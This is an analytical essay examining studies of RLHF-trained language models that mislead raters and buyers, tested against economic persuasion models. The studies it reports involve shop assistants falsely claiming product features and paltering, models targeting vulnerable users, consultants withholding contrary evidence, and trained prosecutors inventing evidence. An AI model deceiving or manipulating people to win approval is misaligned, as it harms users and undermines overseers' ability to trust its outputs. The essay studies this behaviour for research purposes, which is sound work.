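*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that can read a shop's full product list before and after RLHF. Such an assistant resembles Milgrom's salesman more closely than a policy trained on the openings of stories does. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth.

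### A shop assistant that knows more than the buyer

Each of 1,200 scenarios offers a buyer three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The assistant's instructions describe eight features of each product, while the buyer sees the prices at most. The buyer insists on one feature, such as 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that has it. Liang and colleagues made three versions of every scenario, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had an entry that left the question open. A language model then read the assistant's reply and classified its claim about that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

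| Cheapest product | Assistant's claim | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | Has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Has the feature | Uncertain | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Has the feature | Lacks it | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Entry leaves it open | Has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Entry leaves it open | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Entry leaves it open | Lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | Has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
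| Lacks the feature | Uncertain | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| Lacks the feature | Lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |

After RLHF, the assistant claimed the feature for two thirds of the products that lacked it. Llama-2-7B, an older model, changed similarly, and its rate of such claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

The false claims do not seem to come from confusion about the products. Liang and colleagues asked the model whether each product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. The correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to buyers fell from about 0.62 before RLHF to 0.34 after it. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than less aware of it. Answer probabilities are a rough measure of belief, as they acknowledge, but this is still better evidence of an informed sender than Wen and colleagues had for their programming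 model.

### Who rated the assistant during training?

The same group had trained both models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), using feedback from a language model instead of people. Llama-3.1-70B played a buyer who had visited two shops. It read both conversations and chose the more satisfying service. The training set for each task contained 10,000 of these choices. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although both papers call it RLHF.

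To check how well the language model stood in for people, the group showed ten scenarios to human participants, 30 for each scenario. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the model. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios overall would still match all ten about one time in twenty.

The simulated buyer chose between the shops before finding out whether the product was suitable. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and buying nothing at 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest product in the shop scores 1 if it has the feature. A buyer who thinks this has probability *p* therefore expects

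*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from buying it. An assistant can raise that expectation by raising *p*, whether or not the product is any good. If satisfaction follows the expectation, training on immediate satisfaction rewards the assistant for changing the buyer's beliefs, as in a persuasion model.

### How much is a positive claim worth?

Suppose that half of the cheapest products have the required feature. Using the figures for Llama-3-8B, a buyer who hears the assistant claim the feature should believe it with probability

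before RLHF: 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.118) = 0.88

after RLHF: 0.978 / (0.978 + 0.679) = 0.59

A reply that makes no positive claim becomes more informative. The probability that the product has the feature after such a reply is 6%, down from 12% before training, because the trained assistant almost never fails to recommend a suitable product.

This pattern resembles the optimal persuasion rule, under which the sender makes a strong case for every correct answer and for some of the wrong ones. With a prior of 0.5, making a strong case for 68% of the wrong answers would be optimal if the receiver's threshold were 0.60. But nothing in the training set that threshold. A buyer whose only alternative is to buy nothing should accept any probability of at least 0.5, so the optimal sender could recommend every product. The 68% may reflect only how far the model had moved when training stopped.

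Buyers with a good alternative should be harder to convince. In one example from the RLHS paper, a $1,010 television has no stated resolution and a $1,438 one has 8K, which the buyer requires. Suppose the buyer knows that the dearer set is suitable. Buying it scores 1 if the cheaper set lacks 8K, and 1,010/1,438, or 0.70, if the cheaper set has it. The buyer should choose the cheaper set only if

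2*p* − 1 ≥ 0.70*p* + (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be at least 0.87. A positive claim just meets this standard before RLHF and falls far short of it afterwards. In the example, the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction claimed that the cheaper set had 8K, and the simulated buyer chose it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's formulas apply to these claims because they depend only on how often each message accompanies each state of the world, not on whether the message is true, but Milgrom's model does not because it rules out false statements. Most of the change in the claims table comes from false or unsupported statements, so the table is a poor guide to the selective use of real evidence.

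### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, which they define as making technically true statements that mislead by leaving out important context. This is close to cherry-picking. In one scenario, a buyer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two models, at $302 and $363, have one. The entry for a third, at $268, does not specify the filter. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two suitable models and correctly identified the cheaper one. After RLHF, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless, but didn't mention that its filter type was unknown.

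It also called the $268 model a popular choice among customers, which nothing in its instructions supports. So even this example of paltering contains an invented claim, and a count of replies with paltering can include replies that mislead by invention as well as by selection.

A second language model, o3-mini, labelled the shop replies for four faults: paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, and "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement). Liang and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each fault related to the buyer's score on the scale from −1 to 1, holding the other three constant.

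| Fault | Increase after RLHF | Associated change in buyer's score, before RLHF | Associated change in buyer's score, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | −0.15 | +0.04 |

The paper gives the increases with a percent sign, but they are probably percentage points, because the chart plots the share of replies with each fault, though the text never gives the shares before and after. If 20% of replies had a fault at first, a rise of 57.8 points would bring that to about 78%, while a relative rise of 57.8% would bring it to about 32%.

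Paltering increased much less outside the shop, by 7.9 on 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and by 4.1 on political questions. The models had trained on shop conversations, so most of the new paltering seems specific to that setting.

The harm estimate of −0.89 is large, almost equal to the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. However, the regression does not control for whether the cheapest product had the required feature. An assistant has little reason to palter when the cheapest product is suitable, so paltering may have been more common in scenarios where buyers were likely to do badly anyway. It is also unclear whether the buyers were human. The paper describes their decisions as human, but it does not describe any new group of human shoppers, and it takes its scoring method from the RLHS paper, where a language model played the buyer in the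 main experiments.

The labels are also uncertain. Liang and colleagues compared o3-mini with people on 30 scenarios, none of them from the shop, with ten participants judging each scenario for each fault. The participants barely agreed with one another about paltering, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched their majority verdict in 70% of scenarios. It matched every verdict that at least 80% of participants shared, but there may have been few of these because agreement was so low. In a second check, 92% of individual judgements about paltering agreed with the model, but those participants had read its reasoning first.

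A judge that is right 70% of the time on both honest and misleading replies would understate the effect of training. If actual paltering rose from 0% to 100% of replies, the measured rate would rise only from 30% to 70%, or 40 points. The reported rise is larger than that, so o3-mini was either more accurate on shop conversations or partly responding to something else that RLHF had changed, such as a more enthusiastic tone. The claims table is more reliable, because it is much easier to judge whether a reply says a television has 8K resolution than whether it misleads by omission.

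### How human buyers fared

In the RLHS paper, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to act as buyers and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate satisfaction, and half used one trained with the paper's proposed remedy, in which the simulated buyer sees a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

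| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the assistants almost identical first ratings, so they could not tell which one was serving them badly until they saw the result. This is direct evidence that an assistant trained to satisfy a simulated buyer can mislead real buyers.

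The basic persuasion model limits how much an assistant can harm a buyer. A buyer can always score 0 by buying nothing, so a Bayesian who knew how the assistant behaved would not expect to score less. The average score of −0.16 is below that limit, but with about 100 people in the group, the margin of error is roughly 0.17 either way, which just includes zero. Simulated buyers did far worse, averaging −0.71 with Llama-2-7B as the assistant, which is much too low to be chance. Those buyers must have trusted the assistant more than its record justified.

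No participant in the human experiment used an assistant from before training, so the results compare two kinds of training and do not measure how much RLHF changed people's approval or errors. Participants also chose from fixed questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance.

Showing the simulated buyer an outcome still left some incentive to mislead, because the buyer learned only about the product they had bought. The assistant could misrepresent the others without losing reward. For example, one buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with these outcomes shown said that only a $950 model was suitable, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The buyer got a suitable dishwasher and didn't learn about the cheaper one, so they had no reason to complain.

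### When only some users are easy to mislead

The simulated buyer in the shop was the same in every conversation, but real users differ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and varied how many users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

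Average error rates can easily hide a model's targeting of a few vulnerable users. Suppose that all users initially approve 20% of wrong answers, and that training raises this to 100% for the vulnerable 2% and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall false positive rate rises from 20% to 21.6%, which an experiment with a few dozen raters would almost certainly not detect. A persuasion model with one typical receiver would also leave out this targeting, because a sender who can tell receivers apart does best with a separate rule for each. In the main experiment, by contrast, errors rose for most raters.

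### Quotations that the judge can trust

The experiments with the shop and the simulated users do not separate selecting true facts from inventing false ones. The closest tests of selection alone are two 2024 studies in which a model tries to convince a judge using quotations checked against the source. The models are now old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the QuALITY stories to test a set-up called consultancy. A model, the consultant, read the whole story and argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned, which was correct half the time. The judge never saw the story. A tool marked the consultant's quotations as verified if they matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Consultants could write 900 words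 in total about stories several times that long, so, as in Milgrom's model, the judge could infer very little from what a consultant left out.

Khan and colleagues had each consultant write up to 32 drafts, and another model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. This did not train the consultants, but it resembles training on approval because it favours whatever convinces a reader who lacks the text. As consultants became more persuasive, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. The extra drafts helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers and so had less to gain. The basic persuasion model has a similar limit, because once every correct answer comes with a strong case, only the wrong ones can add to approval.

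Human judges did better than the model judges. They were right in 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues then checked every mistake against the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would disprove it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, usually without success, and then could not tell whether it was missing from the story or only from the consultant's replies.

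These figures give a rough rate for successful concealment. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and withheld evidence contributed to 74% of those mistakes, or about 16% of all consultancies. Only consultants arguing for the wrong answer can cause this kind of mistake, and they made up about half of the total, so roughly one in three of them got their answer accepted with the help of evidence they withheld. Neither *Machine Bullshit* nor the main experiment with time-limited raters gives a comparable count. The judges here had no access to the story, so too little reading time doesn't explain their mistakes.

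Another test separated the quotations from the commentary around them. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate when consultants could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and much more accurate when they could only quote. Selected quotations alone were therefore the least misleading form of persuasion. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the consultants' commentary on the quotations, which Milgrom's model leaves out.

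### What training did to the use of quotations

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train their consultants. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that could take in whole stories and rewarded it based on a judge's confidence in its assigned answer. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements. The fine-tuning mattered because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before any consultancy training, although only half of the consultants were arguing for the right answer.

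Training raised the judge's approval of consultants from 36% to 50%, or to 52% by another figure in the paper. The judge became no more accurate, and averaged 68% over the course of training. These figures are enough to estimate both kinds of error. If *a* is the share of correct answers that the judge approves and *b* the share of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct, then

*a* = approval rate + accuracy − 0.5

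*b* = approval rate − accuracy + 0.5

Taking accuracy as 68% throughout gives the following estimates.

| | Before consultancy training | After consultancy training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 36% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 46% | 32% |
| Evaluation error rate | 32% | 32% |

Approval and false positives rose and false negatives fell, as the basic persuasion model predicts. The evaluation error rate did not change, remaining well below the 50% that the judge would get by ignoring the consultant.

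But the consultants did not achieve this by quoting more selectively. After training, they used 70% fewer quotations, although the results varied so much that this trend is barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. Much of their success also depended on the judge. The correlation between how well different versions of the consultant did with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was only 0.51. Through training on approval, the consultants had learned something that worked on one judge, such as repetition, and they used less real evidence. A salesman in Milgrom's model would have kept showing as much favourable evidence as the customer could take in.

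Training had the opposite effect on models with an opponent. In the debate version, two copies of a model defend different answers before the same judge. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words than untrained ones, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Their results with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so their arguments seem to have been more generally convincing. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and their human judges were right in 88% of debates.

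Arnesen and colleagues tested why debate helps by giving the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. Accuracy was 68% with a single consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged separate verdicts on the two, 75% when the judge read both together, and 77% in a real debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing a case for each side. Rebuttal added little, and one-round debates, which allowed no rebuttal, led to equally accurate verdicts. Each consultant still chose passages to suit its own answer, but a judge who read both could see some of the evidence that each had left out.

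## Do the measured approval gains and error rates fit the predictions?

Of the experiments described so far, only Wen and colleagues' experiment measured people's approval and errors both before and after training on a stand-in for human approval. The flaws in the training do not affect the human ratings, which can still show whether raters responded to the outputs as persuasion models predict. Wen and colleagues did not make the calculations below, which use their published figures.

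### Recovering the missing false negative rate

The paper does not report the false negative rate, which should fall if the persuasion models are right, but the other rates are enough to estimate the change. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct, *A* the approval rate, *E* the evaluation error rate, *f* the false positive rate and *g* the false negative rate. Adding and subtracting the earlier formulas for *A* and *E* gives two identities:

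*A* + *E* = *c* + 2(1 − *c*)*f*

*A* − *E* = *c*(1 − 2*g*)

Wrong answers that raters approve count towards both approval and error, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains depends only on how raters treated correct answers. If correctness stays the same, every point by which errors rise more than approval means that raters rejected more correct answers:

change in *g* = (change in *E* − change in *A*) / 2*c*

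Correctness stayed close to one half on the reading task, and Chandna and colleagues put it at about 35% for the initial programming model. On the reading task, the general reward raised approval by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, which implies that false negatives fell by about 2 points if *c* is one half. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so false negatives rose by nearly 10. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so false negatives barely changed. Small changes in correctness make little difference to these estimates. For example, correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, and allowing for this changes the estimated fall in false negatives from 2 points to about 2.5.

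One can also calculate *g* by putting the published false positive rate into the formula for *E* and solving. This gives the level of *g* as well as the change. The table compares the results of the two methods.

| Setup | False positives: published change | False positives: change implied by *A* + *E* | False negatives: change implied by *A* − *E* | False negatives: levels implied by *E* and published *f* |
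|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +24 points | +22 points | +10 points | 45% → 52% |
| Reading, general | +24 points | +17 points | −2 points | 35% → 26% |
| Programming | +18 points | +22 points | 0 points | 34% → 42% |

The two methods disagree only because the rates come from different outputs. The published false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, while approval and evaluation error also include the 50 questions that only one model got right, weighted by how common such questions were.

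That weight could be small or very large, because the models tend to favour one letter, as Chandna and colleagues found. The initial reading model nearly always answered B. If the original trained model had favoured A, the two would have disagreed on nearly nine in ten questions. Those 50 questions would then carry almost nine tenths of the weight in the approval and error rates, and none in the published false positive rate. If the trained model had favoured B, they would carry only about a tenth of the weight in the approval and error rates.

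The estimates based on *A* − *E* are better for measuring changes because they don't mix the two sets of questions, but they are still noisy. The raters saw about 125 correct outputs from each model, so even with equal weights and one judgement per output, a change in the false negative rate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

### Raters did not become kinder to correct answers

In the basic model, an optimal sender makes a strong case for every correct answer, so there are no false negatives. A face-value rater should also reject fewer correct answers as the sender gets more evidence to choose from, because correct answers usually have more good evidence for them. Before training, the raters rejected between a third and almost half of the correct outputs, so the false negative rate had plenty of room to fall.

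With the general reward, there may have been a small fall, and the data are too noisy to rule out one of about 10 points. The programming figures show no clear change in either direction. With the task-specific reward, both methods give an estimate in the wrong direction. After that training, raters approved roughly 65% of wrong answers but only 46 to 48% of correct ones.

The policy's ignorance of the stories could explain why wrong answers gained approval, but not why correct answers gained none. If an uninformed sender, which can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, becomes generally more convincing, raters should approve more of both.

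A more sceptical rater would not explain the task-specific result either, because scepticism towards polished arguments would raise false negatives but lower false positives. To get the result from a persuasion model, one would have to assume that training made the case for wrong answers better and the case for correct answers worse. A sender that wants approval has no reason to weaken the case for correct answers, because it gains as much when a correct answer is approved as when a wrong one is.

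The most informative mismatch in the data is in the false negatives. Almost any account of more convincing writing would predict that approval and false positives rise, but the persuasion models also predict that false negatives fall. The evidence against this prediction is not strong in any single setup, but none of the three shows anything like the predicted fall.

### Would the raters have done better to ignore the arguments?

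In the basic model, a Bayesian rater's error rate is no higher than it would be if the rater ignored every argument. When half of the outputs are correct, that limit is 50%, so the 58.5% error rate after task-specific training appears to clearly violate it.

However, the outputs were not labeled by model, so a rater could not use one rule for the initial model and another for the trained one. If the trained model's outputs resemble trustworthy outputs from the initial model, a perfectly rational rater may do badly on the trained model's outputs and well on the initial model's, because only the average across the two has to stay within the bound.

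| Setup | Error rate before | Error rate after | Average of the two | Always giving one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 50% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 38.5% | 50% |

The average for the task-specific reward is 50.7%. With 500 judgements, its margin of error is at least 4 points either way, so it is indistinguishable from 50%. The raters judged correctness no better than chance, but not reliably worse.

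The last column gives 50% for programming because half of the programs the raters saw were correct. Half of the outputs on the 200 shared-result questions were correct, as was one of the two outputs on each of the other 50, which makes 250 out of 500. A rational rater should have learned to expect this, so 50% is the fair benchmark. Only about 35% of the initial model's programs were correct overall, and in a sample with that proportion, a rater could have got an error rate of about 35% by rejecting every program, which is lower than the raters' actual error rate.

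The published error rates are weighted back to the original mix of questions, so they differ slightly from the rates on the outputs that raters saw. This hardly matters for reading, where about half of the outputs were correct with or without the weighting. For programming, averaging the published false positive rates with the estimated false negative rates gives about 38% on the raters' sample, which is almost the same as the weighted figure and well below 50%.

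The missing label defends the raters' rationality only if they couldn't tell from the outputs which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues found that arguments became more consistent after training, and programs more tangled. A rater who knew how each model wrote, as the theory assumes, could have guessed the source from the style and become more suspicious of the trained model's outputs. If the guess were always right, the bound would apply to each model separately, and 58.5% would be too high. The margin of error on that figure is about 6 points if the outputs count equally, which leaves it above 50%. If the 50 questions on which the models disagreed carry most of the weight, the margin doubles to about 12 points, and 50% falls within it.

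50% is also a lenient standard. The raters had the question, the two answers and three minutes with the story, so they could have formed an opinion without the argument, and a Bayesian should do at least as well with the argument as without it. Wen and colleagues did not have people judge answers without arguments, but the debate study by Khan and colleagues offers a rough guide, since people there chose correctly 60% of the time on QuALITY questions from the question and answers alone. If the raters in the main experiment could have matched this, the limit on their error rate would be 40%. The average of 50.7% would clearly exceed that limit, and the 44.5% for the general reward would be borderline.

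This comparison can't settle the matter because the people and the questions both differed. A decisive test would need the same raters to judge the same questions without seeing an argument. So far, the data are compatible with Bayesian raters mainly because the existing test is easy to pass.

*The Compliance Gap* reports a similar result, that people judging a model from its words do far worse than a check of what the model did, and takes it as evidence that RLHF-trained text is a successful persuasion signal. Optimal persuasion would lead to poor human judgement, but so would arguments unrelated to the truth, which one would expect from a policy that has seen 9% of a story. False negatives can distinguish the two explanations because they should disappear under optimal persuasion, and in the main experiment they did not.

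### How close does the basic model come on size?

The 60% figure makes it possible to work out a prediction without choosing a parameter to fit the results. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, the approval threshold is 0.5, and each rater has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. The sender's best rule is then to make a strong case for every correct answer and for two thirds of the wrong ones. A rater with an unfavourable impression who sees a strong case has odds of

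(1 × 0.4) / (⅔ × 0.6) = 1

that the answer is correct, or a probability of exactly 0.5, and approves. Raters with a favourable impression approve more readily still. A weak case comes only with a wrong answer, and everyone rejects it.

The measured rates after training are below. Wen and colleagues give approval levels only in a chart, so *g* has to be estimated, and the two ways of estimating it produce the ranges for approval and false negatives.

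| | Basic model, raters right 60% of the time alone | Measured, general reward | Measured, task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 26–33% | 52–54% |
| Approval rate | 83% | 65–72% | 54–57% |
| Evaluation error rate | 33% | 48% | 58.5% |

The predicted false positive rate is very close to the measured one in both setups, but the other three rows show that the agreement is probably luck. In the model, raters approve every correct answer, while the real raters approved far fewer. The match is also fragile, because the predicted rate would drop to 43% if the raters' own impressions were right 70% of the time.

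The approval rate could still fit the prediction if training stopped before reaching the sender's best rule, since 83% would then be only an upper limit. Incomplete training explains the error rate less well, because a rater with these impressions who understands the policy errs at most 40% of the time on average at any stage of training.

### The best of two arguments

The face-value model fares better at first sight. Suppose a rater approves an answer if the case for it contains something convincing, and makes no allowance for how the policy found it. Before training, the policy in effect makes one attempt, which convinces the rater with probability *f* when the answer is wrong. After training, it picks the best of *N* attempts. The rater rejects a wrong answer only if all *N* would have failed, so the false positive rate becomes

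1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With the task-specific reward, *f* was 41.0% before training. Two attempts would both fail 0.59 × 0.59 = 34.8% of the time, giving a false positive rate of 65.2%. The measured rate was 65.1%.

Solving for the exact *N* gives 2.0 for this setup, 1.9 for the general reward and 1.9 for programming. A single value of about 2 therefore describes three training runs on two tasks, but the same rule also makes predictions about the other rates. A correct answer is rejected only if every attempt fails, so with *N* = 2 the false negative rate should fall from *g* to *g*². The table uses *N* = 2 throughout, starts from the levels of *g* estimated above, and gives all changes in percentage points.

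| Setup | False positive rate after training: predicted / measured | Change in false negatives: predicted / measured | Change in approval: predicted / measured | Change in errors: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 65% / 65% | −25 / +10 | +24 / +6 | 0 / +16 |
| Reading, general | 72% / 70% | −23 / −2 | +24 / +9 | +1 / +7 |
| Programming | 50% / 48% | −23 / 0 | +21 / +14 | +6 / +14 |

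The predictions are wrong for everything except the false positive rate, mostly by a wide margin. Approval was predicted to rise by more than 20 points in every setup, with about half of the gain in reading going to correct answers. Those answers gained almost nothing, so the actual rise was much smaller. The error rate in reading was predicted to hardly change, because fewer wrong rejections would offset more wrong approvals. In the experiment, nothing offset the additional wrong approvals, so the error rate rose.

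Even the column that fits is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody predicted *N* = 2 in advance and nothing else in the experiment suggests that trained policies have two attempts for every one that the initial policy had. The false positive rates are noisy enough that each setup alone is compatible with an *N* anywhere from a little over 1 to almost 3, so the three estimates fall within 0.15 of each other partly by chance.

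Other formulas fit nearly as well. For example, multiplying the odds of approving a wrong answer by 2.5 gives false positive rates of 63%, 69% and 51%, compared with measured rates of 65%, 70% and 48%. That formula also has one adjustable number, but it contains no assumption about selecting evidence.

The programming results also give reason for doubt. The policy there did not select evidence to show raters, so *N* should have no meaning if it measures how many passages a policy could pick from. Yet the formula fits about as well as it does in reading. It probably reflects only that wrong outputs became harder to reject.

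A stricter test would fix *N* beforehand. Researchers could sample two, four or eight drafts from the initial model, have the reward model choose the best of each set, and show the chosen drafts to raters. They could then check whether the formula predicts approval for both correct and wrong answers from the single-draft rates.

### What a clear failure of Bayesian updating looks like

The main experiment can't rule out Bayesian raters, partly because it recorded yes-or-no verdicts and rough confidence levels that the payments distorted. A receiver that reports its beliefs allows a more direct test. A Bayesian's beliefs must average out to the prior, a condition Cheng and You restate, so the average change in belief over many cases should be zero, no matter how skilled the prosecutor is.

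In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) recreated the courtroom with language models, using 1,221 criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, argued for conviction over three turns, and a larger model played the juror and reported a probability of conviction after each turn. The small model's reward was the rise in that probability plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

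In one version, a "stubborn" juror started with a 0.1 probability of guilt. Before training, that probability already rose by an average of 0.49 with Qwen3-4B as the prosecutor and 0.37 with Qwen3-8B. After training, it rose by an average of 0.86 with either prosecutor, to 0.96. For the average to be that high, the juror must have ended at 0.5 or more in at least 92% of cases. In the basic model, a prior of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5 allow convictions in at most 20% of cases.

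A mistaken prior doesn't explain the juror's extra movement after training. Wei and colleagues assigned the prior of 0.1, and the true rate of guilt could be far higher, so a juror could move a long way and still be reasoning well. But then the extra movement should come from the prosecutor revealing more of the truth. Instead, the prosecutor facing the stubborn juror went from inventing about one claim per case before training to more than six after it, and the juror treated the invented evidence almost as if it were true.

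This rules out the Bayesian model for one language model as receiver. It provides little evidence about selection, because the trained prosecutor relied so heavily on fabrication. The prosecutor also may not have been an informed sender in the sense the theory requires. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether invented claims were true facts about the case, versions from later in training were worse at recognizing the inventions.

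The effect sizes are also a reason not to substitute a language model for human raters. Human approval in the main experiment rose by 6 to 14 points, while a language-model juror moved from 0.1 to 0.96. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the juror is clearly easier to persuade than a person with a story on screen and money at stake. Wei and colleagues also found that larger shifts in belief went with honest strategies such as logical appeals, as well as with misrepresentation and false information. A reward based on belief alone therefore does not single out misleading arguments, and training can reinforce whichever strategy raises belief most easily.

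### Prediction by prediction

The table below compares each prediction with the measurements. The figures for false negatives, average errors and the best of two are the estimates derived above. Where the main experiment has three numbers, they are for task-specific reading, general reading and programming, in that order.

| Prediction | Which model makes it | Sign | Size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
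| Approval rises | Basic model and face-value model | Correct in all three setups | +6, +9 and +14 points, where the best of two implies +24, +24 and +21 | Direction confirmed, size too small |
| False positives rise | Basic model and face-value model | Correct in all three setups | +24, +24 and +18 points, which the best of two reproduces to within 3 points | Direction confirmed, size fitted after the fact |
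| False negatives fall | Basic model and face-value model | Wrong, unclear and absent | +10, −2 and 0 points, where the best of two implies −25, −23 and −23 | Contradicted, though the estimates are noisy |
| Errors stay at or below the rate from ignoring the argument | Basic model (Bayesian rater) | Compatible | Averages of 51%, 44.5% and 38.5%, against a limit of 50% | Not contradicted, but a weak test that task-specific reading would fail if the limit were 40% |
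| Errors barely change in reading and rise modestly in programming | Face-value model with the best of two | Wrong in reading, correct in programming | +16, +7 and +14 points, where the model implies 0, +1 and +6 | Contradicted |
| Average belief stays at the prior | Basic model (Bayesian receiver) | Wrong for a language-model juror | +0.86, where the model implies 0 | Contradicted for that juror, unmeasured for the human raters |

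## Does more time for raters help as the models predict?

All the comparisons so far hold the rater's time fixed. Persuasion models predict that the effect of giving raters longer to check an answer depends on whether the sender can adapt to the extra time. If it can, the extra time may not reduce false positives at all.

### A rater who sometimes catches the error

Let *q* be the probability that a rater catches a wrong answer despite a strong case for it, for example by reading a passage that the argument left out. The rater rejects any answer they catch, and never "catches" a correct one by mistake. Giving raters more time raises *q*.

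Take the courtroom numbers again, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. The sender makes a strong case for every correct answer and for a share *b* of the wrong ones. If the rater checks an answer with a strong case and finds nothing wrong, the probability that it is correct is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *b* × (1 − *q*))

The sender can raise *b* until this falls to 0.5, which happens when *b* × (1 − *q*) = 3/7. That product is also the false positive rate, because raters approve a wrong answer only if it comes with a strong case and passes the check. The rate therefore stays at 3/7, or 43%, until *q* reaches 4/7, where *b* reaches 1 and can't go any higher. Beyond that point, the false positive rate is 1 − *q*, so it falls as *q* rises.

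*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) derives the same turning point from a model in which a device flags some of the sender's lies. A better device makes unflagged claims more credible, but the sender then lies more often, which cancels the gain in credibility. Below the turning point, improving the device therefore changes neither side's average payoff.

To relate *q* to reading time, suppose a story takes 15 minutes to read and a single passage, equally likely to be anywhere in it, exposes the wrong answer. Then *q* is the share of the story the rater has read. The fixed sender in the table keeps the rule that was best when raters could not check at all.

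| Reading time | *q* | Adapting sender: wrong answers with a strong case | Adapting sender: false positive rate | Fixed sender: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 minutes | 0.2 | 54% | 43% | 34% |
| 6 minutes | 0.4 | 71% | 43% | 26% |
| 9 minutes | 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 17% |
| 12 minutes | 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 9% |

Against the fixed sender, false positives fall from the first minute. Against the adapting one, more than eight minutes of reading achieve nothing.

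The number of passages that count against a wrong answer matters as much as the time raters have. In the story about the ferry pilot, there are eight such sentences. If any one of them were enough to expose the wrong answer and they were scattered at random, a rater who read a fifth of the story would see at least one 83% of the time, which is well past the turning point. In practice, a single sentence is rarely enough, so the rater's chance of catching the wrong answer would be lower.

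The flat stretch also exists only if the sender's best rule without checking is to make a strong case for only some of the wrong answers. On the reading task in the main experiment, half of the answers are correct and the threshold is 0.5, so the best rule without checking is to make a strong case for every wrong answer. The turning point is then at *q* = 0, and extra time should help immediately against either kind of sender.

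Above the turning point, the sender's best strategy in Min and Ederer's model is to sometimes claim that a correct answer is wrong, because a rater who catches that lie will certainly approve the answer. Claims that an answer is wrong then become weaker evidence against it, so the rater approves some wrong answers that the sender has truthfully called wrong. At *q* = 0.8, this raises the false positive rate from the 20% given by the formula 1 − *q* to about 24%. A policy trained to argue for its answers is unlikely to do anything similar, so the formula is probably the better guide.

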